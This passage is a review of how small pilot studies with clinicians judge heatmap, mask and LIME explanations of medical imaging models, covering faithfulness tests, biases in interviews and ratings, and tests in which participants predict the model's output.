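# Pilot studies with clinicians for judging whether model explanations help

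## Heatmaps, masks and what it means for them to help a clinician

Software that interprets medical images gives a clinician an answer, and developers often add a picture meant to show which part of the image the answer came from. A pilot study shows that picture to a small group of clinicians, usually five to thirty, and records what they say about it or do with it. Few papers on explanation methods test them on people. How much a small study can show depends on how the software computes the picture and on what "helps" means.

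Suppose a patient has a fever and a cough, and a neural network trained on many labelled X-rays returns "pneumonia" as its advice on the patient's chest X-ray. A saliency map, or heatmap, is an overlay that colours each part of the image by its estimated influence on the model's output. Here it shows a patch over the lower part of one lung, red in the middle and fading to blue. A radiologist will naturally take the patch to mean that the model found something there, but it is harder than it looks to tell whether it did.

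### How a heatmap and a mask come about

A common way to compute the colours is Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced for ordinary photographs. A convolutional network, the usual kind for images, passes the picture through many layers. By the last of these the picture has become a stack of small grids called feature maps, each of which responds to some learned pattern, perhaps a hazy texture or a curved edge. Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the value of feature map $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, and $y^c$ for the model's raw score for pneumonia. Grad-CAM takes the gradient, that is, how much the score would rise if a given cell rose a little, and averages it over all $Z$ cells of the map. The average is that map's weight:

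$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

The method then multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results cell by cell, and sets every negative total to zero (the operation called ReLU):

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Suppose there are only two feature maps, with weights 0.5 and −2. A cell where their values are 4 and 0.5 comes to 2 − 1 = 1 and gets some colour. A cell where they are 4 and 1.5 comes to 2 − 3 = −1 and stays blank. Selvaraju and colleagues dropped the negative values because such cells probably belong to some other category in the picture, and because keeping them made the maps worse at locating objects. A Grad-CAM map therefore shows only evidence for a category, so a patch of clear lung that lowered the pneumonia score is left blank.

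The grid is also coarse, at 14 by 14 cells in the original paper's networks. Software stretches it to the size of the X-ray, so the soft contour that seems to follow a lung border comes mostly from interpolation.

A mask explanation starts from the image instead of the inside of the network. It is a region, found by hiding or keeping parts of the picture, that is enough to sustain or to destroy the model's output. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, posed the search as an optimisation problem. Let the mask $m$ give each pixel $u$ a value between 0 and 1, where 1 keeps the pixel and 0 replaces it with a baseline such as the average colour $\mu_0$. The altered image is then

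$$\Phi(x_0;m)(u) = m(u)\,x_0(u) + (1-m(u))\,\mu_0$$

and the search for the smallest region that keeps the class score $f_c$ high is

$$m^* = \arg\min_m \; \lambda_1\sum_u m(u) \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_u \lVert\nabla m(u)\rVert^\beta_\beta \;-\; f_c\big(\Phi(x_0;m)\big)$$

The first term penalises every pixel kept, which makes the region small. The second penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, which makes it smooth, and $\beta$ sets how steeply that penalty rises. The last term is the score on the altered image, with a minus sign because the search minimises the total and the score should stay high. The two $\lambda$ values weight size and roughness relative to the score. *NeuroMask* (Alzantot, Widdicombe and colleagues, 2019) builds a mask with the same three components. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a later variant that fixes the mask's area in advance,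 which removes the need to tune the size penalty.

Fong and Vedaldi developed the smoothness term for the reverse problem, finding the smallest region whose removal makes the score drop sharply. They needed it because an unconstrained search can lower the score without removing the object. On a photograph of a cup, the mask left the cup in place and added fine swirls along its rim, which were enough to lower the score. The two versions of the problem can also give different regions for the same image. If a patient has pneumonia in both lungs, one visible lung may be enough to keep the score high, so the score drops sharply only when both are hidden.

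The baseline may also be a problem. Fong and Vedaldi tried a constant colour, random noise and blur. On an X-ray, none of these is clearly "nothing", because healthy lung is dark from the air it holds, and a mid-grey fill might look like the haze of pneumonia.

Detectors, which are models trained to find lesions, produce a third kind of overlay by drawing a box or outline around each lesion. These look much like heatmaps or masks on screen, but they are part of the model's output about the patient and may be wrong about where the lesion is. A heatmap or mask is meant to explain the model, and can be used to explain a detector's boxes. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) tests heatmaps made for this purpose. Detector boxes are easy to confuse with explanations because heatmaps can also be turned into boxes. Selvaraju and colleagues did this by keeping every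 cell above 15% of the maximum and drawing a box around the largest connected piece. A study that reports that "explanations" helped clinicians find nodules may have tested a detector's boxes, which are additional advice about the patient.

### Four questions in one word

When a paper reports that an explanation helps, "helps" may mean that the explanation is faithful to the model, that clinicians understand the model better, that they trust it more, or that they make better decisions. Studies often don't distinguish between these meanings.

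Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed, while plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking, since anyone who knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the US Food and Drug Administration, gives a medical example. If a flawed classifier tells sick patients from healthy ones by the patient information printed in the background of the image, a heatmap that highlights the printing is faithful but looks absurd.

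A similar invented example shows how all four answers can differ. Suppose one ward marks its X-rays with a lead letter, many of its patients have pneumonia, and the model has learned to rely largely on the letter. One overlay colours the letter. Another colours the lower lung whenever the model's advice is "pneumonia", regardless of what the model used. A radiologist reads ten X-rays. She would get seven right alone, and the model's advice is right on eight.

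With the faithful overlay she sees what the model is doing, so she stops trusting it, ignores its advice and scores seven. She makes better decisions with the unfaithful one, scoring eight, because she misunderstands the model completely and follows its advice every time. At a hospital that uses no lead letters, where the advice is right on five cases in ten, she would score five with the unfaithful overlay and still score seven with the faithful one. A faithful overlay doesn't guarantee understanding either, since a less suspicious colleague might take a coloured letter for a software glitch and learn nothing from it.

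Jacovi and Goldberg give another invented case, in which a text classifier highlights random meaningful words when it is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users make better decisions with these highlights because the punctuation alerts them to errors, even though none of the highlights reflects the model's reasoning. Better decisions therefore don't prove that an explanation is faithful. Trust is a poor measure of either decision quality or faithfulness. Mattioli and Pelillo (2026), in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, warn that plausible but unfaithful explanations may produce misplaced confidence, and object to evaluations that equate trust with user satisfaction.

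### What a developer can test without clinicians

Of the four, only faithfulness can be tested without people, and a simple test can reveal gross failures. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end, and recomputed the heatmap at each step. This erases what the network learned, so a map that depends on that learning should change. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed. Maps from guided backpropagation, a method known for crisp pictures, did not, and neither did those from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation maps by Grad-CAM maps. The unchanged maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that involves no model.

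This is hard to reconcile with an earlier result. Selvaraju and colleagues showed 54 online workers pairs of heatmaps from a stronger and a weaker network that had both given the same correct answer, and asked which network seemed more reliable. On a scale from −2 to 2, the workers favoured the stronger network by 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and by 1.00 with guided backpropagation. They drew correct conclusions from pictures that barely depend on whether a network has learned anything. The two networks had different architectures, which alone may have made the pictures differ.

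Two papers criticise the randomisation check. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that its outcome depends on the task and the data, and that guided backpropagation passes a modified version. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) reports that randomisation results differ from those of occlusion tests, which hide parts of the image and measure how the output changes. Both tests depart from normal use, since randomisation scrambles the model and occlusion feeds it strange images. In the original Grad-CAM paper, Grad-CAM agreed only weakly with occlusion, with a rank correlation of 0.254 (1 would be perfect agreement), but it still did better than the older methods in the comparison.

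The other common test measures how much a heatmap overlaps with regions that experts have drawn. In the "pointing game", a map scores a hit if its hottest point falls inside the expert's region. A 2022 benchmark, covered for the radiology press in Ridley's *Solving the 'black box'*, compared seven heatmap methods on ten chest X-ray findings. Grad-CAM did best, but all seven located the findings less well than radiologists did, especially when the finding was small or had a complex shape.

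It is easy to read too much into such scores. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, kept the size of the box that each heatmap implied and changed only its position. For an enlarged heart, a box in a fixed place hit the target every time because the heart is in roughly the same place in each image, so a good score for that finding isn't evidence that the heatmap is informative. In normal images, overlap can't be measured because there is no lesion. In the breast MRI examples of *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), most methods picked out the lesion in a malignant case but disagreed with one another in a case without one.

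More fundamentally, overlap with an expert's drawing measures a heatmap's plausibility, not its faithfulness to the model. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained a brain tumour classifier to keep its heatmaps consistent when the image was flipped or cropped. The hottest point then fell inside the tumour in 36% of images, up from 27%, but tests of faithfulness gave mixed results. When they restored pixels to a blank image in order of heat, the score recovered somewhat faster than before, which suggests better faithfulness. When they deleted pixels in that order, the score fell more slowly, which suggests worse faithfulness. A test that removed whole regions showed no difference. These are small shifts from one dataset and one training run per split, but they give no reason to treat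 the gain in overlap as a gain in faithfulness. Similarly, Qiu's own method had better overlap than Grad-CAM under strict scoring but produced the least faithful maps of the three methods he compared.

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, examined whether maps that pass the randomisation check contain information that could help readers, the clinicians who interpret cases in an experiment, catch a model's mistakes. Their Grad-CAM maps passed the check. Between 47% and 66% of the findings their two models flagged were false alarms, depending on model and hospital. The researchers measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest and whether that separated correct flags from false ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For one of the models, at the hospital that had supplied the training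 data, the maps scored 0.484 and the model's own confidence scored 0.646. At two hospitals in Hanoi, the maps did better, at 0.618, but confidence still scored higher, at 0.685. It seems that a false alarm usually rests on strong evidence in a sensible place. However, radiologists look at more than whether the colour falls on the chest, and Chapagai and colleagues ran no study with readers, so we don't know what readers would have made of the maps.

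Lago and colleagues propose testing first for consistency under small changes to the image, then for plausibility, then for faithfulness, and only then for usefulness, which they believe medical professionals must assess. This order saves clinicians time, but the heatmap on the printed patient information would fail the plausibility test and might never reach a clinician, even though it would have exposed the flaw.

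### Users, tasks and pilots

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sorted evaluations by who takes part and what they do. Randomisation and overlap scores are "functionally-grounded", meaning that they involve no participants and use a formal measure as a proxy for the quality of the explanation. They argued that this is reasonable once experiments with people have shown the measure to be a good proxy, which is in doubt for heatmaps. "Human-grounded" evaluation gives ordinary people a simplified task, such as choosing the better of two explanations or predicting the model's output from one. The comparison of networks by online workers was of this kind. "Application-grounded" evaluation has real users do the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses. Doshi-Velez and Kim also include experts doing a shortened or partial version of the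 task, which is what most studies with clinicians involve. For example, with no patient waiting, a radiologist reads a fixed set of old X-rays.

A pilot study is a small study that investigators run to test a design, find its problems and estimate what they need to know to plan a larger one, such as how long a case takes, how much clinicians differ from one another, and how often advice changes their minds. A study in which ten radiologists read sixty X-rays with and without a heatmap is a pilot if its results are used to plan the next study, but not merely because it is small. If the paper concludes from those results that heatmaps improve diagnosis, it is treating the study as a trial, and readers of the paper should judge it as one.

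## What clinicians say in interviews and ratings

The cheapest kind of pilot collects clinicians' opinions but doesn't measure their decisions. A developer recruits five to ten clinicians, shows each a few cases with the model's advice and an explanation, and asks what they think of it. Studies of this size are the norm. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) cites a review in which studies of medical explanations averaged 8.3 participants and never had more than 21.

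### From thinking aloud to themes

A session often begins with the clinician thinking aloud as she works through a case, while a researcher takes notes. This picks up things she might leave out of a considered answer, such as which part of the screen she ignored or what she first thought a red patch meant. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *VBridge*, used the technique while building a tool that predicts complications after children's heart surgery and shows how much each item in the patient's record contributed to the prediction. They interviewed six clinicians for an hour each using a rough mock-up, spent three months building a working prototype, and then watched three of the six think aloud as they explored it. This gave them seven design requirements. All six clinicians wanted to see normal ranges, because the model used quantities such as the trend of the pulse during surgery, and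 doctors have little sense of what trend is normal. All six also wanted a link from each explanation to the original record. One said that checking the record without a link would take 10 to 20 minutes.

Clinicians may also be given rating scales, usually statements such as "the explanation was understandable" with five answers from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Developers can compare the scores across versions, but it is often unclear what the scores measure. In *Fusion-Based Brain Tumor Classification Using Deep Learning and Explainable AI* (2025), three radiologists gave a classifier's explanations 4.4 out of 5 for usefulness and 4.0 for how well the heatmap covered the region they would expect. The second score measures plausibility, and the first may largely measure it too. When two radiologists rated chest X-ray heatmaps for *Anatomy-Grounded Weakly Supervised Prompt Tuning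 for Chest X-ray Latent Diffusion Models* (2025), their scores rose with how much the maps overlapped reference boxes that neither radiologist could see (correlations of 0.46 and 0.43), so the ratings partly duplicated what a computer can calculate from the boxes.

Interviews can bring out the reasons behind a rating. Most are semi-structured, meaning that the researcher prepares open questions and follows up on the answers. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units about a tool that warns up to eight hours ahead that a patient may deteriorate. They first tried their questions on one participant and revised them, and at least two researchers attended each interview.

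Researchers then use thematic analysis to turn the transcripts into findings. In this study, one researcher labelled passages with short codes, a second checked the labels, and the two settled every disagreement. They made a codebook from the first transcript's codes, revised it as they worked, and grouped the codes into broader themes. Finally, they emailed the preliminary findings to the participants (member checking), and 8 of the 14 replied. A second coder guards against one person's idiosyncratic reading of the transcripts, and member checking guards against misunderstanding, but neither can recover what participants held back. Six of the 14 mentioned that they trust accurate predictions more than accurate explanations, but this doesn't mean that the other eight disagree, because interviewers don't put the same statement to everyone in an open interview.

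### Why praise comes easily

The wording of an interview question can lead clinicians to say that an explanation helped. Asking "How did the heatmap help you?" implies that it did, while a clinician asked "What did you use to reach your answer?" can leave the heatmap out. Rating scales can also lead people, because some tend to agree with any statement they read and most satisfaction items are positive statements.

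An explanation also looks better when compared with a weak alternative, and a label can be enough to make an alternative seem worse. Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock (2026), in *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes*, gave 48 people pairs of computer mice, keyboards, search engines and chatbots. The two items in each pair worked identically and differed only in their looks and in a label, "old" or "new". Up to 77% of participants preferred the item labelled new, while their performance changed much less. A developer who shows clinicians "our new overlay" next to an established one can expect some of them to prefer it whatever its merits.

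Unmatched examples can also affect a comparison. Wagner and Schlippe asked 33 physicians and medical students to rate several kinds of explanation for chest X-rays. Heatmaps scored 2.73 out of 5 for understandability, below a box around the finding (3.67) and no explanation at all (3.24). They also came last of these three for speed and practical use. By contrast, when *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) asked radiologists about heatmaps in the abstract, 65% of residents and 79% of senior radiologists called them essential. But Wagner and Schlippe drew their examples from different datasets and methods. Their sample heatmap was for a partly collapsed lung and their sample box was for air around the lung, so some of the gap in ratings may come from the examples.

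The developer's presence probably matters most. In *“Yours is Better!” Participant Response Bias in HCI*, Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012) interviewed 450 people in Bangalore, 200 of whom watched the same video clip on two identical phones. The interviewer mentioned that one phone ran her own new player. People were about 2.5 times as likely to prefer that phone as the other, and five times as likely when the interviewer was a foreigner who needed a translator. Some groups saw a visibly degraded clip on her phone, and rickshaw drivers still preferred it when the interviewer was foreign. Psychologists use the term “demand characteristics” for cues that suggest which answer is hoped for. A consultant talking to a doctoral student may feel less pressure than a rickshaw driver talking to a foreign researcher, but clinicians in pilots are often the developer's colleagues. For example,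 all four clinicians who evaluated VBridge had helped design it, and all four praised it.

### Seven radiologists and five maps

These pressures mostly favour praise, so harsh criticism deserves more weight. Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues (2025) received plenty of it in *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy*. They trained a network on 1,371 MRI images to recognise distal myopathy, a group of inherited muscle diseases. It correctly classified about 95% of images from patients outside its training set. A senior radiologist had outlined the diseased areas on only five images, so the study with clinicians used those five. Seven radiologists with one to nine years of experience first marked the relevant regions themselves. They then commented on the model's heatmaps, filled in a satisfaction scale and said how much they trusted the model.

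The researchers measured overlap with two scores. Let $R_p$ be the heat at pixel $p$ and $G$ the set of pixels inside an expert's outline. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of all the heat that falls inside the outline:

$$\mathrm{RMA} = \frac{\sum_{p \in G} R_p}{\sum_{p} R_p}$$

Relevance rank accuracy ignores how hot each pixel is and looks only at the order. It takes as many of the hottest pixels as the outline contains, $K = |G|$, and gives the fraction of them that lie inside:

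$$\mathrm{RRA} = \frac{|P_{\text{top-}K} \cap G|}{|G|}$$

If the outline contains 100 pixels and 39 of the 100 hottest pixels fall inside it, the rank score is 0.39. Measured against the senior radiologist's outlines, the five maps had an average rank score of 0.39 and an average mass score of 0.30. The table gives each map's mass score and the range of scores when the seven radiologists' own markings are used instead.

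| Map | Heat inside the senior radiologist's outline | Heat inside the seven radiologists' markings, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.04 to 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.04 to 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.00 to 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.01 to 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.00 to 0.84 |

Map 5 accounts for much of the average, and its score depends almost entirely on whose outline serves as the standard. Scores also depend on the outline's size. One radiologist's outlines gave the highest score on all five maps, probably because they were the largest, and a larger outline contains more heat wherever the heat falls. A map with evenly spread heat would score exactly the share of the image that the outline covers, so 0.14 is a poor score for a large outline but a respectable one for a tiny outline.

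Abbaspour Onari and colleagues point out that on the rank score, the maps matched the senior radiologist better than five of the seven radiologists did. But the score puts a person who marks only the clearest patch at a disadvantage, because it always counts as many heatmap pixels as the outline has. One radiologist's markings lay 97% inside the senior's outlines but had a rank score of only 0.25, most likely because they covered just a quarter of the area.

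Low overlap is more likely to come from an unfaithful map than from a model that relies on the wrong part of the image. The researchers blurred each image step by step, once starting with the hottest pixels and once with the coolest, and recorded the model's confidence. If the map is faithful, confidence should fall much faster when the hottest pixels are blurred first. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average difference was 0.002, so on average the hot areas seem to have affected the model's confidence no more than the cool ones. One weakness of the test is that fatty muscle is bright on many of these scans, and a large bright patch may remain visible after blurring.

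None of this rules out a shortcut, because an accurate model may still rely on one. For example, 70% of the diseased images but only 47% of the healthy ones came from one of the two scan types in the dataset. That difference is far too small to explain 95% accuracy, but there may be others. On some images, there may also be nothing wrong with either the map or the model. The model only has to decide whether disease is present, and one clearly abnormal muscle may be enough for that, whereas the senior radiologist marked all the altered areas. Overlap can't distinguish these possibilities, especially when the experts disagree with one another as much as they did here.

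The radiologists' comments are easier to interpret. They called the highlights "very broad and generic", complained of colour outside the region of interest, and expected more symmetry between the two sides of the body. None of them agreed that the maps avoided irrelevant areas. Five of the seven said they distrusted the model, and the other two said they tended to distrust it. They answered the one question about trust just after criticising the maps, and no group judged the model without maps, so we can't tell how much of the distrust the maps caused. But all seven had used AI tools before and rated their own understanding of AI as fairly high, so inexperience is unlikely to explain their distrust.

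### Explanations that agree with the clinician

In *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices*, Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues (2025) found clinicians much more positive. Working with the UK's medicines and medical devices regulator, they gave eight clinicians ten synthetic patient records and asked which patients were at high risk of a heart attack. The clinicians gave their own diagnosis first, then saw the model's diagnosis, its confidence and a bar chart explaining the diagnosis. The charts came from LIME, a method that makes many slightly altered copies of a record, runs the model on them, and fits a simple formula to the results. The bars show how strongly each item, such as age or a history of angina, counts for or against high risk.

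All eight clinicians said the explanations made them more confident in their diagnoses, particularly when the model's answer and the chart fitted their clinical knowledge. Most had at first disagreed with the model on six of the ten patients, and in five of those cases clinicians switched to the model's answer. Accuracy rose overall, but for one high-risk patient they gave up a correct diagnosis for the model's wrong one. Clinicians saw the model's answer and the chart at the same time, so the chart may have had nothing to do with these changes. The choice of cases also made the model look more accurate, since four of its five high-risk predictions in the pilot were right, compared with 43% in the wider test data.

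Rahman and colleagues heard similar views in intensive care. Twelve of their 14 participants indicated that they trust a tool more when it matches their own reasoning, and one doctor preferred an explanation because "it fits with my ground truth". The researchers conclude that explanations matter most when clinicians first decide whether to trust a tool, and less as they become familiar with it. This is plausible, but they interviewed each person once, about a prototype on a screen, and the participants' previous experience was with simple scoring rules or paper charts. The conclusion therefore rests on how clinicians expect to behave and on a published theory of how trust develops. The participants also seemed untroubled when two explanation methods gave different reasons for the same alert, as long as the alert was accurate. Every alert they saw was accurate, so the study doesn't show whether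 they would tolerate conflicting reasons for a false alarm.

A clinician's approval of an explanation that confirms her view is weak evidence that the explanation is faithful or useful. Suppose a radiologist suspects pneumonia in the lower right lung and the overlay colours that spot. She is pleased, but in the lead-letter example she would have preferred the unfaithful overlay to the faithful one, so her approval is a poor guide to faithfulness. Her approval also doesn't show that the map helps her diagnose, because an explanation can improve a diagnosis only by changing it, and she approves most when it changed nothing. If she and the model are wrong in the same way, the agreement makes her surer of the mistake. Doctors and models also often agree simply because both have learned that angina goes with heart attacks.

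In the VBridge sessions, for example, a clinician saw that the model gave most weight to a long operation and a long time on the heart-lung machine, and said, "This is exactly what I expected." Later he found that the model had given little weight to a sudden drop in the child's pulse, which he thought was probably the key event. He still judged the prediction trustworthy. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had not fully evaluated the risk of confirmation bias.

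### Raters from another field

Clinicians are scarce and expensive, so developers sometimes ask other people to rate explanations. For *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) recruited 65 graduate students with at least a year of experience in computer vision. The students rated heatmaps for images of clothing and everyday objects from three versions of a network. One was trained normally, one was trained to resist deliberately misleading images, and one combined that resistance training with a step that smooths the network's internal feature maps. The study measured trust with the statement "Based on this explanation, I trust the model's classification."

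The students' average trust rose from 2.02 out of 5 for the ordinary network to 3.08 and then 3.14 for the next two versions. Meanwhile, accuracy on the clothing images fell from 89.9% to about 80%, with a similar drop on the everyday objects, and a standard measure of the maps' faithfulness barely changed. The less accurate networks withstand deliberate attacks much better, but a student could not have seen that in a heatmap. The students' comments suggest they were responding to how the maps looked. They called the ordinary maps "too noisy" and liked the smoothed ones because the colour "better matches the object".

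Anyone can see that the network has correctly identified a shirt and whether the colour on the explanation map follows the shirt's outline. A radiologist looking at a thigh muscle may be unsure of the correct answer, and she judges the colour by anatomy, as the myopathy group did when they asked for symmetry. Students can tell a developer that a map is cluttered, but they cannot know that it marks a muscle the disease rarely affects, or that nobody on a ward would have time to look at it. Recruiting 65 students makes the average ratings more precise but no more relevant to clinicians.

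### Problems that opinions can uncover

Interviews and ratings are much better at finding faults than at establishing benefits. If one radiologist misreads a colour scale, the developer doesn't need a comparison group or a large sample to know that it can be misread. A handful of clinicians will usually run into the most common problems.

In the myopathy study, one radiologist thought that the colour scale was misaligned with an artefact in the image. Others judged the maps by how well they covered healthy muscle, although the senior radiologist's outlines marked disease. Members of the group seem to have interpreted the colours differently, which a legend or brief instruction might have prevented.

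Clinicians also point out information that explanations leave out. Nine of the 14 people Rahman and colleagues interviewed wanted the patient's history and other illnesses alongside the alert. Ten wanted information they could act on, such as the trend in vital signs. One nurse said that a patient's length of stay added little as an explanation, because everyone knows long stays bring complications.

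Workflow problems are harder for developers to foresee because they know their own displays too well. In workshops before the heart-attack pilot, the data scientists found the LIME charts simple, but the clinicians said the charts would take too long to read on a busy ward. Another display showed which changes to a patient's record would turn high risk into low risk, and one of the changes it suggested was lowering the patient's age.

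Some of these faults are easy to fix. For *Cross-modal triage network* (2026), a consultant radiologist graded 116 chest X-ray heatmaps by how well the hottest spot matched the disease. After clinicians commented on how readable the maps were, the researchers switched to a colour scheme with more contrast and had 12 of the cases graded again.

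## Tests of whether clinicians understand the model

A clinician who says she understands a model may be mistaken. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 97 papers with user studies and found that explanations made people feel they understood a model better but had mixed effects on how well they did when tested. In a test, clinicians answer questions about the model that have right answers, instead of rating their own understanding. The developer can usually check the answers by running the model.

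### What a test can ask

In forward prediction, also called forward simulation, the participant sees a new case without the model's output and predicts that output. In counterfactual prediction, she sees a case with its output and predicts what the output would be if the case were changed, for example if a grey box covered the lower right lung. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) treats both as forms of simulatability, the degree to which explanations let a person predict a model's output. In error detection, she sees the output and judges whether it is right. She may also look through a series of cases and decide whether the model relies on an irrelevant cue. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists cues that medical models have used, including chest drains and side markers on X-rays, surgical ink on photographs of skin, and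 traces that people cannot see.

Explanations can give away the answers to test questions. If the software draws a heatmap only when it finds pneumonia, a participant can predict the output by checking for colour. Similarly, in counterfactual tests, a mask found by hiding parts of the image already shows what happens to the output when the masked region is hidden. A fair question is about a different region or a new case.

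### A worked example of scoring

Suppose a model answers "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" and is right on 85% of X-rays. A radiologist who always makes the correct diagnosis has to predict its answers. She ignores the heatmaps, gives her own diagnosis each time and scores 85% without knowing anything about the model. More generally, if the model is right on a share $a$ of cases, she is right on a share $d$, and their mistakes are unrelated, she will score

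$$ad + (1-a)(1-d)$$

because with two possible answers they agree when both are right or both are wrong. If she is right on 90% of cases, she still scores 78%.

*Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) used texts chosen so that every method was right on 80% to 90% of them. Participants first classified the texts unaided, which shows how well they would have done using only their own judgement.

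A better test set makes guessing strategies fail. It could contain 40 X-rays: ten with pneumonia that the model recognises, ten with pneumonia that it misses, ten without pneumonia that it clears, and ten without pneumonia that it wrongly flags. The radiologist who gives her own diagnosis now scores 50%, as does anyone who answers "pneumonia" every time. Collecting 20 errors from this model takes about 133 X-rays with known diagnoses, and more if it makes one kind of error less often than the other.

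The test also needs a group that sees the same cases and outputs without heatmaps, because people learn from the outputs alone. The researcher then scores the cases the model got right separately from those it got wrong. Here are invented results for two groups:

| Group | Correct predictions when the model is right | Correct predictions when the model is wrong | Score on the 40 cases | Score if the model were right on 85% of cases |
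|---|---|---|---|---|
| No heatmaps | 90% | 20% | 55% | 79.5% |
| Heatmaps | 85% | 50% | 67.5% | 79.75% |

The heatmaps helped people anticipate many more errors, but on an ordinary mix of cases the benefit would almost vanish.

### Predicting the next output

The main experiments of this kind date from 2020 to 2022, and their participants were lay people or had technical backgrounds. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people with technical backgrounds to predict whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. Participants saw each photograph beside 12 similar ones with the network's results. Half the participants also saw heatmaps for the 12 examples, but not for the photograph they were asked about.

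Participants correctly predicted 60.7% of the network's results with heatmaps and 55.1% without (p = 0.045), a gain of less than one photograph in 14. The network had reported the animal in ten of the 14 photographs, correctly or not, so a participant who answered "yes" every time would have scored 71%. Across all groups, participants predicted 79.4% of correct detections but only 46.9% of false detections and 36.7% of misses. They expected the network to be right about two-thirds of the time, but it was right on six of the 14 photographs.

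The heatmaps changed what people noticed. When participants with heatmaps listed what they thought the network was sensitive to, 84% of the features they named were things a heatmap can highlight, such as ears and legs, compared with 55% in the groups without heatmaps. Blur and poor lighting can also affect a network, but a heatmap cannot point to them because they are properties of the whole image. Heatmaps were nearly useless when the network missed an animal, because they showed very little evidence.

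Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a larger and better controlled experiment with 1,150 online workers. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the network's outputs and then predicted its outputs on seven new images, without heatmaps. Each person saw only one kind of heatmap, no heatmap, or a sham explanation that coloured whatever stood out in the picture and did not involve the network. The researchers measured the benefit of an explanation as a ratio:

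$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P(\psi^{(K)}(x)=f(x))}{P(\psi^{(0)}(x)=f(x))}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the network's output on image $x$, $\psi^{(K)}(x)$ is the prediction of a person who studied $K$ examples with explanations, and $\psi^{(0)}(x)$ is the prediction of a person who studied the same examples without explanations. A value above 1 means the explanations helped. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions in the last round for three of the conditions.

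| Task | No heatmap | Sham explanation | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 62.9 | 61.4 | 84.1 |
| Two families of leaves | 78.6 | 80.2 | 82.4 |
| Kit fox or red fox | 58.8 | 48.5 | 54.1 |

In the first task, the network relied on the background, such as snow, and a heatmap made that easy to see. Grad-CAM raised accuracy from 61.6% to 82.5%, averaged over the three rounds. On leaves, three other heatmap methods gave a clear but smaller benefit, while Grad-CAM's gain was not statistically significant. None of the six methods helped on the foxes.

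Colin and colleagues think this is because heatmaps show where the important evidence is but not what it is. Colour on a fox's ear doesn't show whether the network responds to the ear's shape, size or fur. They also found that heatmaps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two categories looked alike, and that standard faithfulness scores poorly predicted how much a method helped. Many radiology questions are more like the fox task than the husky task. For example, pneumonia and excess fluid can both cloud the lower lung, and a coloured patch there doesn't show why the model predicted one rather than the other.

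Prior knowledge complicates all these tests, so Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, used a task about which participants had no prior knowledge. They showed 200 lay participants wavy lines that a simulated AI sorted by whether one short stretch held a peak or a valley. A heatmap marked the stretch, and the researchers controlled how accurately it did so. After 20 practice trials with feedback, participants correctly predicted 69% of the AI's outputs when the heatmap matched the stretch exactly and 62.5% when the overlap was 85%. At 70% and 55% overlap, their accuracy was close to the chance level of 50%.

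Many participants scored near chance even with perfect heatmaps, and only 14 of the 51 who saw those heatmaps could name the pattern. Some predicted well but described the wrong pattern, so it helps to ask participants to describe the pattern as well as make predictions. Participants' ratings of the explanations were related to their scores only when the heatmaps were perfect, which is another reason not to rely on ratings.

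### Predicting the effect of a change

To run a counterfactual test, a developer covers part of an X-ray, asks the clinician whether the output will change, and then runs the model on the altered image. About half the chosen regions should change the output. Otherwise a clinician can do well by always answering "no change", since most parts of an X-ray make little difference. As with masks, it matters what the developer fills the covered region with.

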